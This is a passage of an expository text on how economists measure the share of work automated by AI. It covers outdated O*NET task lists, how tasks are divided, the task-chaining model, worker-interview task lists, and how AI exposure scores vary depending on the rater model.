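Job advertisements describe the work itself. *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (2020), by Enghin Atalay and three co-authors, uses advertisements from the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* between 1950 and 2000. The economists tracked how often words associated with routine and nonroutine tasks appeared. They found a larger shift away from routine work than earlier research had, a substantial part of it within narrowly defined job titles. This fits the suspicion that the DOT understated change. The newspapers came from a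 few large cities, but the economists checked that the advertisements were spread across occupations in much the same way as employment in the census.

Richard Freeman, Ina Ganguli and Michael Handel found the same thing more recently, using O*NET data. *Within-Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) compares how much of the change in job characteristics between 2005 and 2015 came from people moving between occupations and how much came from changes within occupations. Changes within occupations accounted for much more. Some of that may only reflect a change of method, because O*NET was still replacing its DOT-based data in 2005.

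If most change happens within occupations, counting occupations is a poor way to judge how fast work is changing. *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*, which Gallup wrote for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, cites a 2017 finding by Robert Atkinson and John Wu that occupations had appeared and disappeared more slowly in recent decades than in earlier periods. That could be true even if the work of secretaries, software developers and many others had changed greatly under the same occupational codes. Gallup concluded that no statistical agency had a comprehensive way of measuring how new technologies affect jobs.

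An automation share has the same weakness. Its employment figures come out every year, so it reflects a move from clerical work to nursing fairly quickly, but it doesn't reflect a change in what clerks do until somebody surveys clerks again.

### Missing tasks and dead tasks

An old task list can omit tasks people have started doing and include tasks they have stopped doing. These two errors can skew the measured automation share in opposite directions.

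A hypothetical secretary's task list is out of date. It still includes shorthand, which nobody in the office takes any more, and leaves out training new staff. The hours are those the work would take without AI.

| Task | Actual hours | Hours on the old list | Fraction AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters and documents | 20 | 20 | 0.7 |
| Dealing with callers | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Training new staff | 10 | Not listed | 0 |
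| Taking shorthand | 0 | 10 | 0 |

AI does 14 hours of the writing and 2 hours of the calls, so its true share is 16/40, or 40%. If the list left out only the training, the share would be 16/30, or 53%. If it included the training but kept the shorthand, the share would be 16/50, or 32%. With both errors the share is 16/40 again, which is correct only because the two errors cancel out. A reader of the published 40% could not tell that a quarter of the hours behind it were never worked.

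Either error can also change the share in the opposite direction. If the missing task is internet research and AI does 90% of it, the true share is 25/40, or 63%, and leaving the research out lowers it to 53%. If a researcher scores shorthand as fully automated because software can transcribe dictation, keeping shorthand on an otherwise correct list raises the share from 40% to 52%. Leaving out a task raises the share if AI does less of it than of the other work, and lowers it if AI does more. Keeping an obsolete task raises the share if the task is scored as more automated than the other work, and lowers it if it is scored as less automated.

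O*NET probably has more missing tasks than obsolete ones, because a single new survey can remove an obsolete task, while adding a new one usually takes two. Some of the missing tasks may be ones that only people do, such as checking AI's work. Others may be work that people now give to AI but that no employee had time for before, and leaving these out makes the measured share of tasks done by AI too low.

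O*NET's 25% cut-off for keeping tasks does little to separate tasks that are dying out from those just starting to spread. If 15% of workers do a task, a single survey can't show which is happening.

Not every occupation's task list includes obsolete tasks, though. Brookings' 2026 analysis *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* mentions training programs for car mechanics that still concentrate on carburetors, which new cars haven't had for 30 years, but O*NET's tasks for mechanics are up to date.

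### New industries in 2026

Brookings looks mainly at jobs that come with new technologies, and finds several that official statistics miss. One is the biomechatronics technician, who maintains the robots and automated bioreactors in drug factories. The occupation has no SOC code, so government data count these workers among industrial machinery mechanics, mechanical engineers or bioengineers. Brookings looked for them in online career profiles from the data company Revelio Labs, and found that the number of people maintaining machines in pharmaceutical manufacturing grew from about 26,000 in 2008 to 57,000 in 2025. Some of that growth may only mean that more people have put their careers online. But employers in North Carolina are advertising for this mix of skills, and a community college there is starting a course.

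Industries are hard to classify too. Brookings found that ten quantum computing companies could plausibly fall under about ten different industry codes. For semiconductors, counting suppliers as well as the main industry code nearly tripled the number of job postings. The choice of industry codes matters a great deal to a state planning its training budget, but it matters less for estimating an automation share, because a welder has the same occupation code in a chip factory as in a shipyard.

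An occupation can have its own code and still be forecast badly. In August 2025, BLS projected that employment of nuclear technicians would fall by 8% between 2024 and 2034. Job postings for them rose by about 68% in 2025, as technology companies signed deals for reactors to power data centers. BLS then projected 1% growth for 2025 to 2035. Postings were the earlier signal in this case, but they count what employers say they want. Brookings also describes colleges that trained technicians for electric vehicle fleets and then found that the local jobs hadn't appeared.

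Federal data on AI itself have similar gaps. In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, Beech (2026) points out that surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI and don't connect the answers to what happens to their workers. She concludes that federal data can't yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labor market.

The electrician is probably the most important example in Brookings for an economy-wide automation share. Base Power, a Texas company that installs home batteries, advertises for a "journeyman electrician", but its systems send power in both directions between the grid and the house, which takes skills that O*NET's description doesn't fully cover. There are more than 700,000 electricians, and their occupational code has stayed the same even though some of their jobs have changed. By contrast, the 57,000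 people who maintain machines in drug factories are less than 0.05% of American workers, so listing the wrong tasks for them hardly changes the total.

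## What counts as one task

Even an up-to-date list can give a misleading automation share, because the share depends on how the list divides work into tasks. Suppose a bookkeeper has two tasks, recording payments and phoning customers who pay late. If AI records the payments unaided, it does one task out of two, or 50%. If an analyst then replaces "record payments" with three tasks (read the invoice, enter the amount and file the receipt), AI does three tasks out of four, or 75%, although the bookkeeper's day hasn't changed. If the analyst had split the phone calls into three tasks instead, the share would have fallen to 25%.

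If every task counts equally, splitting one task into three steps makes the same work count three times. Weighting tasks by hours would remove this effect, since the three steps together take as long as the original task, but O*NET doesn't record hours. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) estimates hours from O*NET's frequency ratings by assuming that every task in an occupation takes equally long each time. Under that assumption, splitting a daily task into three daily tasks triples its estimated hours, so the effect remains.

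Official lists differ widely in how finely they divide work. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) finds 114,873 task entries in the 1977 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and 20,024 in a 2018 release of O*NET. Both lists cover most of the economy, so the dictionary has nearly six times as many entries for roughly the same range of work. The researchers had to let one statement in either list match several in the other. O*NET's level of detail is also uneven, and the research institute Epoch AI calls its broad entry for computer scientists "really vague".

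### Cutting work into standard pieces

Cai and colleagues broke O*NET's tasks into "atomic activities", each made up of a verb and an object, to deal with compound statements like the proofreader's, which combines archiving, research and reading. For example, "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs" contains "Select method". They started with 20,950 statements and got fewer atomic activities, 15,989, because the same activity can appear in many statements. They then arranged these under 1,113 more general activities in a tree with three main branches, for acting on information, acting on physical objects and interacting with others.

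Researchers can use the tree to guess where AI could be used, without having to test every activity. If AI can write, it can probably write reports and emails. A researcher can overrule the guess for exceptions such as deeply personal love letters. To see where AI is already in use, Cai and colleagues sorted 13,275 AI applications from an online directory into the tree. About 92% of them fell under 6.8% of the activities.

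Standard pieces make occupations easier to compare, because an entry no longer gains weight from having more sentences. But the researcher still has to choose which level of the tree to count. One group of activities, which includes "Create budget", contains 222 atomic activities, and the directory has AI applications for 99 of them. AI has reached the group if it counts as one activity, but 45% of it if each atomic activity counts separately. Dividing the activities further could lower the figure, since software that draws up a household budget may be no use to a hospital. "Select method" must likewise cover choices that have little in common.

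### Why neighboring steps matter

Even if everyone agreed on how to divide work into tasks, an automation share would still treat each task as separate. But whether AI does a task may depend on who does the tasks before and after it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this dependence.

In the model, making a product requires every step in a fixed sequence. The economists' example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result, which the economists call augmentation. AI can also do several consecutive steps in one go, forming a "chain" in which a person checks only the last step. The earlier steps are automated, because no person is involved in them. If the data scientist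 asks AI for a draft report and it fetches the data and runs the analysis along the way, those two steps are automated and the drafting is augmented.

The chain saves time because a person checks once instead of after every step. The drawback is that AI has to get every step right, and if it fails, the person has to ask for the whole chain again. If AI succeeds at step $i$ with probability $q_i$, and prompting AI and checking the last step takes time $t$, the expected human time for a chain of steps from $\ell$ to $r$ is

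$$\frac{t}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \cdots \times q_r}$$

Their numerical example has three consecutive steps. The table treats the units as minutes.

| Step | By hand | Prompting and checking AI once | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI, step checked on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, the person should do A and B and AI should do only C, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Giving AI all three steps and checking only C takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. AI therefore ends up doing B, even though it gets B wrong 70% of the time and a person does it in about half the time. This is because AI handles A very reliably, and doing B by hand would break the chain between A and C.

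The result depends on the final check being quick and catching every failure. Demirer and colleagues argue that chains would still be worthwhile if checking a longer one took somewhat more time. But their model doesn't include undetected errors, and a person who reads a finished report may not notice that AI fetched the wrong data two steps earlier. Where such errors are expensive, firms will presumably check more often and use shorter chains.

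The order of the steps can also affect whether a firm uses AI. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand, or 6 minutes per attempt to prompt AI and check its work, with a 70% success rate. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand, or 3.5 minutes per attempt with AI, with a 30% success rate. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI, and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI does both with a single check, and the job takes about 24 minutes. A score based on the four steps would be the same for either order.

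The same numbers suggest that automation can advance in jumps. As AI gets better at both easy steps, it takes them over once its success rate reaches about 61% if they are adjacent, but not until 75% if a hard step separates them. Until then, its improvement doesn't change the share.

Chaining can also change the task list. The data scientist's five steps have become three tasks: defining the question, getting and checking a report, and presenting it. If O*NET surveyed data scientists now, they might well list those three. A person takes part in each, so the automation share would be zero. Under the old list it would be 40% if the steps counted equally, because AI does two of the five alone.

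To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know whether AI can do each step, whether people use AI for it, and where it comes in the sequence. They took the first from existing exposure scores and the second from Anthropic's data on how people use its chatbot, Claude. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they used a catalogue of business processes in which practitioners list activities in the order they do them and, separately, had a language model put each occupation's O*NET tasks in order.

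The steps AI did were next to each other far more often than chance would produce, whichever source the order of steps came from. AI was also more likely to do a step in workflows where it did the neighboring steps, compared with similar steps in other workflows. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did fewer steps where the exposed ones were scattered.

Relying on a language model to order the steps is an obvious weakness, but the same method largely reproduced the order of steps in the practitioners' catalogue and in logs recorded while people worked. Neighboring steps may have something else in common, such as a team that likes using AI, which is harder to rule out. Claude's users also aren't representative of workers. So the evidence is consistent with the chaining model but doesn't show that chaining is the cause.

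Chaining may also help explain why people with similar jobs use AI differently. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey in which workers used generative AI for a wide range of tasks, but in most of those tasks fewer than half of the workers used it. Habit and employers' rules are at least as plausible as explanations. Whatever the reason, one task statement can cover both people who have handed the work to AI and people who do it by hand.

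### Asking workers what they do

Both of these AI studies start from O*NET's tasks. *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, built new task lists for six occupations, including software engineering and legal work, from interviews with people who do the jobs.

*Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a system that interviewed 132 workers about their everyday work, put their answers into a standard form with the help of AI, and merged similar ones into task statements. The interviews produced 2,726 reports of tasks, about 21 per person, which the team reduced to 202 statements. Another 318 people in the same occupations rated the statements for relevance and importance. Analysts at the National Center for O*NET Development accepted all 202, although that doesn't add them to the O*NET database. Phil Lewis,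 one of the paper's authors, works at the center.

The table compares the two lists for the six occupations, using figures from EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database*. The second row comes from workers whose answers the team hadn't used to build the list.

| | O*NET 31.0 | TaskNet |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements | 118 | 202 |
| Share of tasks reported by other workers that the list covers | 79% | 89% |
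| Share of activities in job postings that the list covers | 70.2% | 72.5% |

TaskNet matched 75% of O*NET's tasks. The other 30 or so didn't come up in the interviews. Some may be obsolete, and some may be too rare for about 22 interviews per occupation to catch. Of TaskNet's statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing O*NET task.

O*NET lacks 79 of TaskNet's 202 task statements, or 39%, but it lacks 21% of what other workers reported doing. The two figures may differ because people mention the missing tasks less often, or because TaskNet divides some work more finely. The 123 TaskNet statements that have a counterpart in O*NET match only about 88 O*NET tasks, which suggests that the interviews split some of those tasks into several statements.

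The estimated share of work that AI has automated depends on whether we count task statements or reports. Suppose AI does half of the work that O*NET lists and an unknown share of the rest. If every task statement counts equally, the true share could be between about 30% and 70%. If the missing tasks count only for the 21% of reports that they account for, the range is about 40% to 60%. The ends of these ranges are unlikely because they assume that AI does all or none of the missing tasks. In the study, the new lists raised some estimates of AI exposure and lowered others, so moving every estimate in the same direction would not correct for the tasks O*NET misses.

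Few of the changes seem to come from AI. A research post by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI, attributes only five new or reshaped tasks to AI, including designing prompts and reviewing AI-generated legal material. Most of the 79 were therefore probably missing for other reasons, such as O*NET's small samples or its focus on tasks typical of an occupation.

### Work that nobody lists

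Even a better list can miss some of what people do at work, because some of it is hard to write down as a task. For example, a nurse notices that a new colleague is about to make a mistake, or an office manager decides which of two deadlines to miss. Neither would probably mention this in an interview about her tasks, but a hospital or office where nobody did such things would soon be in trouble.

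In 1993, the industrial psychologists Walter Borman and Stephan Motowidlo distinguished task performance, which is how well people carry out the duties of their job, from contextual performance, which includes helping colleagues, volunteering for extra work and following rules when it is inconvenient. They argued that contextual behavior is much the same in every occupation, that employers seldom make it a formal duty, and that it depends more on personality than on technical skill. The first two points also explain why it rarely appears in O*NET's task statements, which describe what is particular to each occupation.

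A study of 421 US Air Force mechanics by Motowidlo and James Van Scotter found that task performance and contextual performance contributed independently to supervisors' overall ratings of the mechanics. This shows that supervisors value contextual performance, but it doesn't show how much time that takes, and an act such as warning a colleague may take ten seconds.

O\*NET may start to cover contextual performance. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review written for the program, notes that most research on AI's effect on work comes from economics and computer science, with less from psychology. It proposes 16 indices of AI's impact, including four for task performance and four for contextual performance.

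In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors rated how much language models could speed up O*NET tasks. They concede that it is unclear whether occupations divide entirely into tasks, and that the approach may leave out tacit skills that people need to do a job well. They add that if the division doesn't represent how people really work, their results would be largely invalid.

One partial remedy is to tell the scorer more about the job. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) gives a language model each task along with six facts about the occupation from O*NET's surveys, such as how much the work involves face-to-face discussion and responsibility for other people's safety. The prompt includes a warning that these facts are averages for the whole occupation and don't describe the particular task. The added facts can make the score for a listed task more realistic, but they give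 no weight to unlisted work.

AI may do less of the work that task lists leave out than of the writing and analysis that fill them. Cai and colleagues found no AI applications in their directory for conferring, collaborating, authorizing or assigning work. However, they sorted each application by its main purpose, so a writing tool that also helps people collaborate would count only as writing.

### When an incomplete list is good enough

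Defenders of task lists can reply that a list doesn't need to be complete to show change, as in the example of the insurance clerk's video calls. If $u$ is the fraction of working hours that the list leaves out, the true automation share is

$$A = (1-u)\,A_{\text{listed}} + u\,A_{\text{unlisted}}$$

Suppose an employee works 40 hours, 8 of them on unlisted tasks that AI doesn't do. If AI's share of the listed work rises from 50% to 60%, its share of all the work rises from 40% to 48%. The listed share overstates how much of the work AI does, but both shares grow by a fifth. If AI's share of the unlisted work also rose by ten points, its share of all the work would rise by ten points too.

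The reply is good as long as $u$ stays constant and AI's share of the unlisted work doesn't change on its own, but either condition can fail.

If AI saves the employee time on the listed work, her employer may want more of the unlisted work that AI doesn't do, such as calling angry customers and sorting out disagreements between departments. If this unlisted work grows from 8 hours to 16 while AI's share of the listed work rises to 60%, AI does 19.2 hours out of 48. The true share is still 40%, but the published figure has risen by ten points.

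AI may also start doing the unlisted work. Suppose it still does 60% of the listed tasks but also takes over 4 of the original 8 unlisted hours, perhaps by scheduling people's work and chasing late contributions. Its true share rises from 48% to 58%, but the published share doesn't change. A system that coordinates other people's work could take over such work in many occupations at once, because nearly all of them involve coordination.

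Firms can also rearrange who does what. OpenAI notes in a report on AI at work that most task-based studies of AI start from an occupation's current activities and so assume that each worker's tasks are fixed, a limitation the economist Joshua Gans discussed in 2026. Once AI makes some activities cheap, a firm may give what is left of three jobs to one person, and the old task lists would then describe three occupations that no longer exist there. Even the model by Demirer and colleagues, which lets firms redraw jobs, keeps the underlying steps fixed.

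TaskNet found that O*NET missed about 21% of what workers in six occupations reported doing. Researchers could measure whether that figure is changing by interviewing people in the same occupations every year or two, though the interviews would only cover work that people think to mention.

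## Scores of how exposed each job is to AI

To calculate an automation share, a researcher needs to know what fraction of each task AI does. Nobody has measured that for all of O*NET's 18,800 tasks, so researchers usually substitute an exposure score. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?*, the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all use task-based exposure to describe which workers AI may affect. Most of these scores start from O*NET. Putka and colleagues looked closely at 19 studies of AI's impact on work and found that 16 used O*NET data.

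### Scores from abilities and from patents

In 2021, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published one of the most cited indices. They took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and language modeling, from a list kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They asked people on a crowdsourcing site whether each application was related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, which include written comprehension and finger dexterity. The more applications people linked to an ability, the higher its exposure.

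An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by how much the occupation relies on each one:

$$E_k = \frac{\sum_j p_{jk}\, m_{jk}\, s_j}{\sum_j p_{jk}\, m_{jk}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the exposure of ability $j$, and $p_{jk}$ and $m_{jk}$ are O*NET's ratings of its prevalence and importance in occupation $k$. Suppose written comprehension has an exposure of 8 out of 10 and finger dexterity has an exposure of 2. A job that relies on comprehension four times as heavily as on dexterity scores (4 × 8 + 1 × 2) / 5, or 6.8.

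This method doesn't rate individual tasks. A proofreader presumably scores high because the job requires a lot of reading, but the score doesn't distinguish marking errors from consulting authors. The links between AI applications and human abilities also only show that the two are related. Someone can consider image recognition related to eyesight without claiming that software sees as well as a person.

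For his 2019 index, Michael Webb extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "recognize image", from AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task statements. A task scores higher the more often its pairs appear in the patents, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by each task's importance and frequency. He did the same with patents for robots and for ordinary software. The index doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what AI can do, but it reflects what inventors were trying to build before today's chatbots existed. A patent also doesn't show that the invention works well enough for an office to buy it.

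### The halving test

The 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs* used a more specific test, which was whether a language model would at least halve the time each task takes, at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped.

The rater imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model of the time. The model takes in and produces text, handles about 2,000 words of input, and lacks facts from the past year unless the worker includes them. The rater then gives the task one of four labels.

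| Label | When it applies | Example in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model wouldn't halve the time at equal quality, or the task needs a lot of human contact | Repairing defective products after an inspection |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone, in a chat window, would at least halve the time | Applying theory to create new computer technology |
| E2, exposure with software | The model alone might not, but software that is easy to imagine building on it would | Prescribing allergy medication |
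| E3, exposure with images | The model would need a system that can read and create images | Reading text from PDFs |

The analysis merges E3 into E2. The economists acknowledge that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because it was easy for raters to apply, and set it fairly high because they expected AI to save less time in practice than the raters estimated. Felstead, Gallie and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, used a 25% threshold, so a task on which AI saves 30% of the time counts as exposed in their index but not in the American one. They also linked the ratings to what British workers report doing.

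E2 is the hardest category to interpret, since it covers software that didn't exist when the raters imagined it. The paper therefore counts these tasks in three ways. If an occupation has $n$ tasks, of which $n_1$ are E1 and $n_2$ are E2 or E3, its score is

$$\frac{n_1 + \delta\, n_2}{n}$$

where $\delta$ is the credit that a task gets if it needs extra software. Setting $\delta$ to 0 gives the score called alpha, one half gives beta, and 1 gives zeta. Beta is the paper's main measure.

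### Scoring the proofreader

GPT-4 itself rated every task, and with all tasks weighted equally, proofreaders had an alpha of 90.9% and a beta of 95.5%. These percentages are consistent with GPT-4 labeling ten tasks E1 and one E2, and O*NET today has ratings for eleven proofreader tasks. Alpha would then be 10/11, beta 10.5/11 and zeta 11/11. If core tasks counted double, as they do in much of the paper, and the E2 task were one of the nine core tasks, alpha would be 18/20, or 90%.

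The paper presents ratings by people as its main results. People rated proofreaders lower than GPT-4 did. Proofreaders aren't among the five occupations people gave the highest alpha, and the lowest of those five scored 66.7%, so proofreaders scored 66.7% at most. Writers and authors were in people's top five on beta and zeta, and their scores show how much the ratings depend on the credit given for extra software.

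| | Credit for tasks needing extra software | Writers and authors | Average share of tasks exposed | Workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | None | 65% | 15% | 3% |
| Beta | Half | 82.5% | 31% | 19% |
| Zeta | Full | 100% | 47% | 49% |

The 19% became one of the paper's best-known results. With the same ratings, it could have been 3% or 49%.

The labeling was uneven. The human raters were the economists and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They mostly rated work activities, which are broader than tasks, without knowing which occupations the activities came from. "Execute sales or other financial transactions," for example, covers both a casino cashier handling cash at a counter and an online merchant working entirely on a computer. The method also put animal scientists among the five most exposed occupations on alpha and beta.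 Barbers scored as fairly exposed too, which the economists attribute to ignoring how important each task is to the job. Weighting tasks by importance didn't change their overall findings much.

People and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks when judging whether the model alone would halve the time a task takes, a rating labeled E1. Each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so two raters choosing at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when the question was whether AI could help at all, with or without extra software. They tended to disagree over meetings and negotiations, where many people would have to change their habits, and over decisions that rules or custom reserve for a person. Their average ratings for whole occupations matched more closely than their ratings for individual tasks, because errors partly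 cancel out.

### Different models give different scores

Many models besides GPT-4 can now apply this rubric, and their scores differ. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico gave the 2023 rubric and the same O*NET tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement on labels was as low as 57%.

Yin's university, Northwestern, published an account of the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, which reports that between 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks were exposed, depending on which AI model rated them. One model rated 3% of occupations as highly exposed, and another rated 51% that way. The models also ranked occupations differently. Claude 4.5 put accountants among the highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 put them much lower.

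Better AI is unlikely to explain these gaps. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 came out in the same year, and the rubric describes the model on which raters should base their scores. A newer rater might base its scores on its own abilities instead, but those scores would not measure what the rubric defines.

The choice of rater also affects research on jobs. Economists often compare how employment changed after ChatGPT's launch in more and less exposed occupations or places. When Yin and colleagues did this with each model's scores in turn, the size of the estimated effect on individual workers varied by a factor of 2.4. For counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant negative effect, while another's gave a positive effect that wasn't significant. These two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the insignificant estimate is compatible with no effect or even a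 small negative one. But a reader who saw only one of them could misjudge the strength of the evidence.

In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) find that ratings are fairly stable across models for purely physical and purely linguistic work. The models disagree most about supervisors and jobs that mix thinking with physical work. An automation share built on these scores would therefore be more reliable for typists than for their supervisors.

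Yin and colleagues think the underlying problem is that researchers are using AI to measure its own reach, which is circular. They also warn against updating old scores by giving the old rubric to a new model, because the new model may be stricter or more lenient than the original rater. They recommend that any study using such scores report results from several models.

Defenders of AI raters reply that people aren't obviously better. Putka and colleagues point out that few experts know both a job and the state of AI well. An accountant may not know what current models can do, and an AI researcher may have a poor idea of what accountants do. Averaging the ratings of many experts evens out their individual quirks but not a gap in knowledge that they share, but the same is true of language models. If one model rates 14% of tasks as exposed and another rates 51%, the size of that gap is more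 informative than the 33% average.

### Exposure or cognitive work?

Raters can agree with each other and still be measuring something other than exposure to AI. Rai (2026) argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that the Felten index and GPT-4's 2023 ratings mostly measure how much thinking a job requires.

Across 773 occupations, the Felten index has a correlation of 0.85 with an O*NET-style index of cognitive ability and −0.91 with one of manual ability. For the GPT-4 ratings, the correlations are 0.70 and −0.83. A single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation in the AI applications behind the Felten index, so separating translation from image recognition adds little to the index.

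Rai's second argument is about wages. Exposed occupations tend to pay more, but among occupations with similar cognitive content, the more exposed ones pay less. Some researchers had found that wages in exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT, as if the scores had predicted the effects of AI. That pattern almost disappears once Rai controls for cognitive content. If a study finds that employment fell in exposed jobs, the cause could therefore be anything that affected office work in those years, such as companies reversing their pandemic hiring.

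The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, found in *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that its measure of AI exposure correlated substantially with measures of how computers had affected workers in the past. That made it hard to tell the effects of AI from the continuing effects of computers.

Language models mostly read, write and calculate, so an accurate score should be higher for cognitive jobs. A correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variation in the GPT-4 ratings unexplained (0.70² = 0.49). Controlling for cognitive content may remove some of the real effect of AI along with the confounding. Rai's result is therefore a stronger objection to studies of wages and employment than to the scores themselves.

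A score that mainly separates desk work from manual work is less useful for estimating the automated share of cognitive work, because the formula already excludes manual tasks. The score then has to distinguish one kind of desk work from another, and raters disagree most there about accountants, managers and supervisors.

Webb's patent index doesn't have this problem, since its correlation is only 0.13 with cognitive content and about zero with the other two scores. Rai adds that nobody has tested whether it measures exposure to AI either. Its low correlation with cognitive content could mean that it captures something distinct or that it is mostly noise.

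### Using 2023 scores in 2026

Lund and colleagues, who work at the AI company Cohere's research lab, are more concerned with how people have used the 2023 scores than with how the scores were made. Government bodies, think tanks and AI companies have built new analyses on them every year from 2024 to 2026. The original paper listed its limits clearly, but people who reuse the numbers often leave those limits out.

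The most obvious limit of these scores is that they go out of date. The imaginary worker in the 2023 rubric has a model that can't look anything up and can take in only 2,000 words at a time. The 2026 rubric in *Who Counts as Exposed?* describes a system that browses the web, works in office software through the employee's own account and plans several steps ahead. Many tasks that needed special software in 2023 no longer do, so a 2023 label of E2 may be wrong in 2026 even if it was right at the time.

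Another limit is that the scores apply to American occupations, so researchers elsewhere need a crosswalk that matches them to another list of occupations. A Danish study of chatbot use in 2025 kept only occupations that matched cleanly between the American and international lists. A British study had to assume that an American job and its British equivalent involve the same tasks. Lund and colleagues also note that O*NET has no separate occupation for data workers, who often live in poorer countries and label the examples used to train AI systems.

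Each occupation also gets only one score, although people with the same occupation code do different work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scores individual job postings instead. Its averages broadly match the 2023 scores for whole occupations, but senior positions tend to be more exposed than junior ones in the same occupation, and exposure changes over time.

Old scores could still rank occupations in roughly the right order. If AI has improved at everything, translators may still be more exposed than dentists, even though the percentages for both are out of date. A government could therefore reasonably use the scores to decide which workers to study first. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the American think tank Equitable Growth, similarly argues that, without better data, the scores give useful approximations of where AI is entering the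 labor market, provided that users are clear about the limitations. But an automation share depends on the percentages, so a correct ranking isn't enough to calculate it.

### Combining indices that disagree

Morgan Frank and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Lund and colleagues, compared a decade of exposure measures and found that they were weakly correlated, and that some pairs were negatively correlated. No single measure predicted the risk of unemployment well.

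This seems to conflict with Rai, who found a correlation of 0.86 between the Felten index and GPT-4's ratings. The difference is probably due to which indices are compared. Felten's crowd workers and GPT-4 both judged whether AI is relevant to a kind of work, and they gave similar answers. Measures based on patents, or on older predictions about robots and software, capture other things. *GPTs are GPTs* reports little relationship between its scores and Felten's, but only after controlling for several other measures, which already account for much of what the two share.

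Frank and colleagues combined five existing measures, giving more weight to the more informative ones. The five included the 2023 scores and three measures from 2017 and 2018, before ChatGPT. The combined measure explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations. Adding it to a model that already included education, skills and region raised the share of variation explained by 18 percentage points, to 75.5%.

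About 12 of the 29.8 points overlap with what education, skills and region already explain, which fits Rai's suspicion that exposure partly restates the kind of job. The remaining 18 points are still a lot for a new variable to add to a model that already explains more than half the variation. If the weights were fitted to the same unemployment data, some of the gain is automatic, because a weighted combination always fits the data it was tuned on at least as well as its best single part does.

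The result supports using several indices to identify workers at risk of unemployment, but the combination isn't necessarily a better measure of what AI can do. An old index of robot exposure may improve the forecast because factory workers lose their jobs to robots or in recessions, and neither should count toward the share of work automated by AI.

### Giving the raters evidence

One response to the 2023 scores is to base scores on published evidence instead of what a model learned about AI in training. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, collected more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026 and 19,000 academic abstracts. For each O*NET task, software finds the most relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with facts about the occupation. The model then applies an updated version of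 the halving test and explains its label.

The model's ratings were more consistent with the evidence than without it. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into their answers. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed the label of more than 20% of tasks without the evidence, but fewer than 1.6% with it. The evidence reduces one source of arbitrary variation, but this doesn't show that the labels are correct.

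Mouchel and colleagues therefore also checked the labels that changed when the model saw evidence. Human judges and other language models both preferred the label with evidence in more than 72% of these cases. The language models also read the explanations, so they may have favored answers that cited sources. The new scores' correlation with records of how people use Claude was 3.5% to 9.2% higher, depending on the rater. That is encouraging, but people's use of AI lags behind what it can do, so even a perfect measure of AI's abilities wouldn't match current use exactly.

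*Who Counts as Exposed?*, by the same researchers, uses seven models from six developers. Each model first splits a task into two to five parts and bases its label on the part that takes the most time, so a small part that AI handles well doesn't decide the label for the whole task. If a building inspector spends three hours on site and ten minutes writing the report, the task isn't labeled exposed, however good AI is at writing.

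They also designed the index so that anyone can reproduce it. It uses open-weight models, which researchers can download and run, and its software can add new evidence on a schedule. Researchers can then compare two versions of the index task by task. This partly answers Yin and colleagues' warning about changing raters. A company may withdraw a proprietary model at any time, but a researcher can keep an open-weight model for years, give it newer evidence, and see what changes when the rater stays the same.

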